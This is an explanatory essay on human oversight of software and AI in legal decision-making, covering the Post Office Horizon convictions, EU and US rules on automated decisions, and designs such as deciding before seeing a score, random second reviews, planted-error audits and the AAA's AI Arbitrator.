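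Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that over 700 sub-postmasters were convicted between 2000 and 2015. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* gives a figure of over 900, which appears to include cases that other public prosecutors brought. Courts began to overturn the convictions only after the sub-postmasters found one another. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained defects that could cause false shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission referred a group of convictions to the Court of Appeal, which quashed 39 in April 2021. Most of the rest stood until May 2024, when Parliament passed an act overturning hundreds at once, after a television drama had made the scandal famous. The courts' own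 procedure for correcting errors was too slow to deal with an error that one computer system had repeated hundreds of times.

In January 2025 the government asked for views on the courts' presumption that a computer was working. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, said that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still described the presumption as current law. The call for evidence has closed, but the presumption remains in force until Parliament or the judges replace it.

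### Institutionalised distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Johann Laux (2023) argues that we should apply the courts' kind of caution to the people who oversee AI, by expecting them to fail and designing their jobs accordingly. He starts from what the sociologist Piotr Sztompka called the paradox of democracy, that citizens can trust a democratic government partly because its rules assume that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, courts and the separation of powers are all precautions against the people in charge.

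Laux distinguishes two kinds of overseer. First-degree overseers can change a decision before it is made, like a judge who reads a risk score and then sets bail. Second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards, like an auditor or an appeal body. Either may lack the skill to spot errors or have a reason not to look for them, such as boredom, lack of time or a wish to be hired again. Laux proposes six principles to counter these failings. The middle column below adds the nearest court equivalent of each.

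| Principle | In court | For people who oversee AI |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Written reasons | Evidence, ideally from experiments, that the overseers do their job well |
| Periodical mandates | A new jury for each trial | Rotation of auditors, so that none depends on one client |
| Collective decisions | Juries and panels | Several people confirm a decision |
| Limited competence of institutions | Separate courts with limited powers | Oversight bodies that can check one another |
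| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals | Complaints, appeals and perhaps liability for careless overseers |
| Transparency | Public hearings | Published results, and openness about whether a person was really involved |

Laux acknowledges the trade-offs. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but gives them less time to learn. Adding people may only amplify their errors, and he notes that two are almost always too few to gain from combining their judgments. He expects every applicable principle to help with bad incentives, but he is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. That gap is serious because most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have lacked skill at choosing when to override, rather than motivation.

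Horizon is a harder test, because English courts already followed several of the principles. Juries decided collectively, and convicted people could appeal. Every trial had a fresh jury, so nobody could capture it, but it also knew nothing about earlier trials. The sub-postmasters lacked justification and transparency, more for the software than for the people overseeing it. The Post Office did not have to show that Horizon worked or reveal what it knew about the faults. Distrust of overseers would have done little for Misra unless the court had also distrusted the software.

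### Which devices would work on an AI judge?

A program could apply a standard of proof more consistently than jurors do, if its confidence matched its accuracy. But someone would have to choose k. Even if a court avoided writing down a number by telling a language model to convict only "beyond reasonable doubt", researchers could work out the model's effective threshold by giving it thousands of cases with known odds. Courts have kept this choice vague, but it would become public, and people who answer to voters should make it.

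Shavell's argument doesn't depend on who decided the case. A tenant who knows that she paid her rent can appeal against a program's decision as well as a judge's. But the appeal must go to a decision-maker that doesn't share the program's mistakes, and a second model may well share them. Hasday imagines a society of robot appeal judges, programmed to deliberate under conditions that favour accuracy. He admits that this borders on science fiction. Until someone shows that such judges make different mistakes from the program under appeal, litigants should be able to appeal from a machine to a person. Written reasons would still help that person find mistakes of law.

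Machines have their greatest advantage in reopening cases. Nobody can have a judge who misunderstood a statute in 2015 decide her old cases again. If a court keeps each program's version and inputs, it can correct a fault, run every affected case again and list the people whose results change. Fujitsu and the Post Office could have begun such a search whenever they confirmed a fault that altered branch accounts. They had the records but little reason to look, so a court that used an AI judge would have to make the search compulsory and have someone other than the supplier do it.

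The same ability makes finality harder to defend. Suppose a court's program gets 5% of cases wrong, and a new version gets 3% wrong. Everyone who lost under the old version now has a measured reason to ask for another decision, and the same will happen with the next version. New human judges don't arrive with published error rates, so courts have rarely had to face this. Rerunning 10,000 old cases might leave 300 errors instead of 500, but people will have sold houses and settled children in new schools in reliance on the first result. A more accurate program can't settle how much disruption 200 corrections are worth. Courts could reasonably reopen prison sentences but leave most property disputes alone.

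A program has no career to protect and can't take a bribe, so the precautions against bad motives would have to apply to the people who build it, buy it and decide which of its faults to disclose. Those precautions also have to protect the person who complains. Misra knew something about her branch that the software didn't show and the jury didn't know, and she said so in court. To use that knowledge, she needed Fujitsu's records and a rule that made the Post Office prove its system worked.

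## What do the rules require of human reviewers, and what would make review work?

The jury in Seema Misra's trial was a human check on a machine, but the law did not require evidence that the check worked. Most newer rules on AI in courts have the same gap. They require a person to make or approve the decision, but hardly any require evidence that the person catches the machine's mistakes.

### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

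Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. Even when a contract or consent allows an automated decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A separate directive covers criminal cases. It bans purely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position unless a law permits them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

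These rules would do little if a clerk could get round them simply by approving the automated result. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Better together*, a paper on fairness in European AI law, notes that in earlier landmark cases the court treated meaningful human intervention as a way to make automated decisions fairer.

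The court didn't define "strongly", and rates of agreement can mislead. The Dane County judge's decisions usually matched the risk score, but they matched it almost as often when the judge hadn't seen it. Finding out whether a judge draws strongly on a score requires knowing what the judge would have decided without it, and courts don't normally record that.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

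The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and AI that does similar work in arbitration. It leaves out purely administrative tools, such as programs that remove names from judgments.

Some listed systems can still avoid the duties if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, or improve something a person has already finished. The exception for preparatory work could cause trouble, because a developer might call a case summary preparatory even though a slanted summary can decide the case. The exceptions don't cover systems that profile people, such as a listed tool that predicts a defendant's behaviour from his record.

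Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the institution that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

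The clause on automation bias turns a psychological concept into a legal duty, but a weak one. A developer could probably satisfy it with a general reminder, which is unlikely to change how a judge decides. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a paper by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, adds that the Act puts the duty mainly on developers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the court decides how much time a judge has for each file.

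Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for courts.

Checking whether oversight is effective is also hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests, such as checklists, can't easily deal with Article 14. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but vaguer requirements. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (July 2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a new checklist on human intervention from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. DLA Piper says the checklist gives organisations a practical way to assess whether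 oversight can work. However, a court could pass that assessment without ever measuring how many errors its oversight catches.

European courts have until 2 December 2027 to prepare, when the duties for listed high-risk systems begin to apply. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them.

### Warnings and advice

The leading American case also relies on warnings. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the formula because the company kept it secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a judge may consider the score only if it doesn't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. She must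 also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some researchers have questioned how the formula classifies minority offenders.

A judge can easily meet these conditions without reviewing anything. She can cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record as independent reasons, and these would support a wide range of sentences. She learns from the warnings that the score could be wrong, but not which scores are wrong or how far to discount them.

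American federal courts have only interim guidance on AI. Their Administrative Office sent it out in July 2025, the same month two judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. The guidance allows judges and their staff to try AI, cautions them against delegating decisions to it, and recommends that they independently verify its output. It also encourages each court to write its own policy.

Elsewhere, most rules focus on ensuring that a human makes the decision. UNESCO's non-binding December 2025 guidelines for courts include human oversight among their principles. Satterthwaite reads the right to a fair trial as a right to a human judge, a standard that a careless human judge would meet. In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that forbids its district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. The policy also requires courts to keep a record of each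 use of AI, including how a person verified the output, which is an unusual and useful requirement.

| Rule | Force | What it requires of the person |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Binding | A real part in the decision, though the courts have not defined how large |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Effective oversight, with no stated way to measure it |
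| *State v. Loomis* | Binding in Wisconsin | Independent reasons for the sentence, after reading warnings |
| US federal interim guidance | Advice | Verification of AI output |
| Kerala policy | Binding on the state's district courts | The decision itself, and a record of how someone checked the AI |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advice | Human oversight, as a principle |

The AI Act requires effective review most explicitly, while the American guidance and the Kerala policy at least require or recommend checking. None of the rules in the table specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch.

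### Are judges the right overseers?

A court that has to appoint overseers under the AI Act may name the judges who use the system, since they already have the authority to reject its output. Banks compared these judges' skills, motives and biases with what the Act requires and concluded that the task is too big for them alone. She proposes a different role for judges in oversight, which she expects to protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

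*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. The judge with forty files can intervene and may be conscientious, but she is short of time and probably tired. She also sees only one case at a time, so she can't know that the tool scores one neighbourhood's residents too high.

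Faas and colleagues also asked experts in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops were small and none of the participants was a judge, but the judge with forty files has a similar problem.

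*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies, so that responsibility doesn't rest only on judges who may lack full control over the systems they use. Finding a biased score requires comparing thousands of cases, which such a body could do. It would need to be independent of the government for the same reason that judges need to be. The body could sensibly look for patterns and test the reviewers, while judges deal with facts that the machine lacks, such as the hospital visit.

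### Deciding before looking

A judge who writes down her own decision before she sees the machine's score can't anchor on the score. In the invented bail case, she would read the police report, hear the lawyer, note "release, no check-ins", and only then open the score. Each note takes seconds to write, and together the notes show how often the score changed her mind, which a court would need to know to apply the SCHUFA test.

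Experiments outside the courts suggest that people rely less on a machine's advice, right or wrong, if they decide for themselves before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that had them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, though people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

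Deciding before seeing the machine's answer may raise both shares in the inequality for when review helps, the share of the machine's errors that a judge corrects and the share of its right answers that she spoils. It should therefore help most where the judge is good or the machine is poor. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges were not good at choosing when to override, and they worked with a machine that decided at least as well as they did, so recording their first view might have made their results worse.

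Deciding first offers less protection against errors in a draft's reasoning. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2024), who found that judges decided the outcome and then had a language model write the justification. Liu and Li warn that the model's arguments always support what the judge already thinks, so she can easily overlook mistakes in them. The model left the judges' decisions unchanged and gave them no reason to reconsider. A judge who decides first would do better to ask the model for the strongest case against her decision.

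### Machines that check people

A court could also reverse the roles, so that the judge writes the ruling and the software checks it for misquoted statutes, missing arguments and cases that don't exist. The judge would think the case through before seeing the software's output, and rejecting a mistaken objection takes much less work than rewriting a mistaken draft. Under the AI Act, software that improves finished human work may also be exempt from the high-risk duties, but software that writes the ruling probably would not be.

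The best evidence for this arrangement comes from medicine. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and alerted them to possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, took part in the study, so courts would want independent results. Court rulings also have fewer agreed answers than medical notes, but such a tool could still catch a false quotation.

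This design saves little time, so a court that wants shorter queues would rather have a machine that writes than one that criticises. That may be why vendors seldom promote it.

### Showing the judge where the doubt is

Nielsen and colleagues blame part of the problem on the chat window, which gives one answer from one model without showing how much that answer might vary. They reexamine the opinions of Kevin Newsom, the federal appellate judge who asked about the trampoline. In a later case, Newsom asked several models the same question many times to look for a common core of meaning. Nielsen and colleagues argue that existing free software could have done this faster and kept a record that others could check.

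They want interfaces that make errors easy to notice and to recover from. When a judge asks for citations, the screen could show several responses side by side and highlight where they overlap. For a long document, the software could highlight the important sentences in the full text, so that a judge who doubts the selection can read the rest. This handles omissions better than a summary does, although a hurried judge may read only the highlights.

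A judge who sees only one AI model's answer cannot tell whether other models would decide the case differently. In an experiment with 99 consumer disputes, reported in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, so the two disagreed in at least 11. Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, also reached different decisions in 11 cases. A judge who saw all three answers would know to read the file closely when they differed. Agreement is less informative, because models often make the same mistakes.

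The case for these interfaces rests mostly on reasoning and reworked examples like Newsom's. Courts need an experiment that measures how many errors judges catch with each kind of screen. This is more important if, as Nielsen and colleagues suspect, judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, when they feel uncertain and the models are more likely to fail.

### Random second reviews

A supervisor who rereads a random sample of decisions can find errors that nobody appealed. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides claims for veterans' benefits, did this for nearly 15 years. A team of lawyers checked a random 5% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any legal error before the decision went out.

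Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) evaluated the programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Because cases were selected for review at random, they could compare the reviewed decisions with the rest. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or the higher court reversed the board. The researchers concluded from internal records that the programme was built to fail at correcting errors, because the board also used it to report its own accuracy, and flagging more errors would have made the board look worse.

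This is rare direct evidence on reviewing legal decisions, and it supports Laux's view that overseers need protection from bad incentives. Second reviewers should not report to anyone whose performance their findings measure. A second judge reviewing a random sample should also not see the first judge's signature, because they may anchor on it.

### Planting errors on purpose

Courts could measure a reviewer's skill directly by giving her some drafts with known mistakes. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A court would use files from closed cases, or correct the errors before any order took effect.

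Suppose a court mixes 50 drafts that each contain one planted error with 450 that experts have found to be sound. The reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors, a rate of 40%. With so few errors, luck matters a good deal. The standard error, which measures how far a rate like this typically strays from the true one by chance, is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

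40% ± 1.96 × 6.9 points, or about 26% to 54%

So the reviewer may catch anywhere from barely a quarter to slightly more than half of such errors. Planting four times as many would halve the width of the interval.

The average may also not show which kinds of error she misses. If 20 of the planted errors were invented cases and 30 were omitted arguments, she might have caught 18 of the invented cases but only two of the omitted arguments. The court would then know to have software check the citations and have her spend her time looking for what the draft leaves out.

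If an audit counted only the errors caught, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Suppose the reviewer in this audit also spoils nine of the 450 sound drafts, or 2%. If the machine gets 1,000 of 10,000 real cases wrong, at these rates she would correct 400 errors and add 180, for a net gain of 220. Allowing for chance in both rates, the gain is probably between about 40 and 400.

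Such an audit may overstate how well a reviewer catches errors, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for an object in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who meets a planted error in every tenth draft may therefore be more alert than she would be in ordinary work. A court could plant errors all the time, which would keep her alert and give her the specific feedback that general warnings lack.

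### What is a reviewer's hour worth?

Careful review takes time, and most courts adopt software to save time. These invented figures compare three ways of reviewing the same 10,000 cases, of which the machine got 1,000 wrong. A quick review takes 15 minutes per case and catches 40% of errors, while a full review takes an hour and catches 80%. Both wrongly change 2% of the machine's correct answers. In the last row, the court fully reviews only 2,000 doubtful cases, which contain 600 of the errors.

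| Review | Hours | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Hours per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of every case | 2,500 | 400 | 180 | 220 | 11 |
| Full review of every case | 10,000 | 800 | 180 | 620 | 16 |
| Full review of doubtful cases | 2,000 | 480 | 28 | 452 | 4 |

Reviewers who concentrate on doubtful cases remove twice as many errors as reviewers who glance at every case, and they take less time. But 400 errors remain in the cases that nobody reads. The result also depends on knowing which cases are doubtful, and a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide. A court would have to keep checking a random sample of the unread cases to see whether its sorting still worked.

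Results from Swedish breast screening are somewhat encouraging for human review. In a trial with more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan. Doctors found at least as many cancers as when two radiologists read every scan, with 44% less reading. Courts, however, have no test for a disputed contract comparable to the biopsy that can confirm a cancer.

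Doubt shouldn't be the only criterion, because an error harms some people much more than others. Sixteen hours of a judge's time is well spent if it spares someone a needless month (720 hours) in jail, but hard to justify for correcting a $50 fine. For small claims over money, a court could let the machine decide and give the loser a cheap appeal to a person. This works only if the loser learns of the decision and can understand it, and many of the people Michigan's computer accused of fraud never saw its questionnaire. Every case involving jail, asylum or child custody should get a full human decision, at least until someone shows that a machine alone does better and the public accepts it.

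### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association has put several of these ideas into practice. Its AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, handles documents-only construction disputes between two parties, and both sides must agree to use it. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's models, and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the association considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues.

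Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work and the owner says he never approved it. Both upload their arguments and documents, and an AI summarises them. Each side checks the summary and comments on it. A human arbitrator then reads the summaries and comments and edits the AI's list of key issues. The AI analyses each issue, the arbitrator responds to the analysis, and the AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the award is due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback stage.

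The parties' check is the best part of the design. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) calls the parties the first level of human oversight. They are good at it for the same reason that losing parties are good at choosing appeals, which is that they know the case and have a stake in finding errors. A builder who knows that the owner approved the work by email, for example, has every reason to notice if the summary leaves that email out. An arbitrator would have to read the whole file to spot the omission.

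The later stages are much less open. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. They therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a glance. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object to the choice. After the award, the arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetic mistakes but can't reconsider the decision, and the parties agree not to call him to testify. The 2025 rules don't require him to record his own view before he reads the AI's.

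A party who suspects that an arbitrator left the decision to a machine may have very little evidence. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party in an ordinary arbitration accused the arbitrator of using AI to decide the case for him. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a filing that offered ChatGPT's opinion as part of the evidence. A law clerk had asked it whether a paragraph seemed machine-written, and it answered that the awkward phrasing suggested so. The court dismissed the challenge on procedural grounds, so how much an arbitrator may delegate remains an open question. The association's guidance for arbitrators requires independent judgment, checks against trusted sources and disclosure of AI use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

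The published results concern speed and cost. The association claims that cases finish 20 to 25% faster and cost 35 to 45% less. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The early figures must therefore have come from tests. The speed figure also doesn't fit the association's other estimate, that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a saving of at least 25%.

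Some of the saving must come from reading less. Feiner notes that an arbitrator normally starts with perhaps hundreds of pages of documents, but here starts with tidy summaries. Yet Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who has led the association, writes that the arbitrator is responsible for detecting and correcting the AI's errors. He can find some of them in the draft, but to find others he would have to read the original documents.

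On accuracy, the association told Feiner only that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human. That would be reassuring about the AI if human arbitrators are usually right, but it doesn't show whether the review works. To find out, the association could compare the AI's draft with the signed award in each case, since it has both, and have some arbitrators decide the same files without the AI. Suppose those arbitrators reached a different result from the AI in 20 of 100 cases, while arbitrators who had read its draft changed the result in only two. Then in 18 cases, the reviewing arbitrators probably approved a result that a person working alone would have decided the other way.
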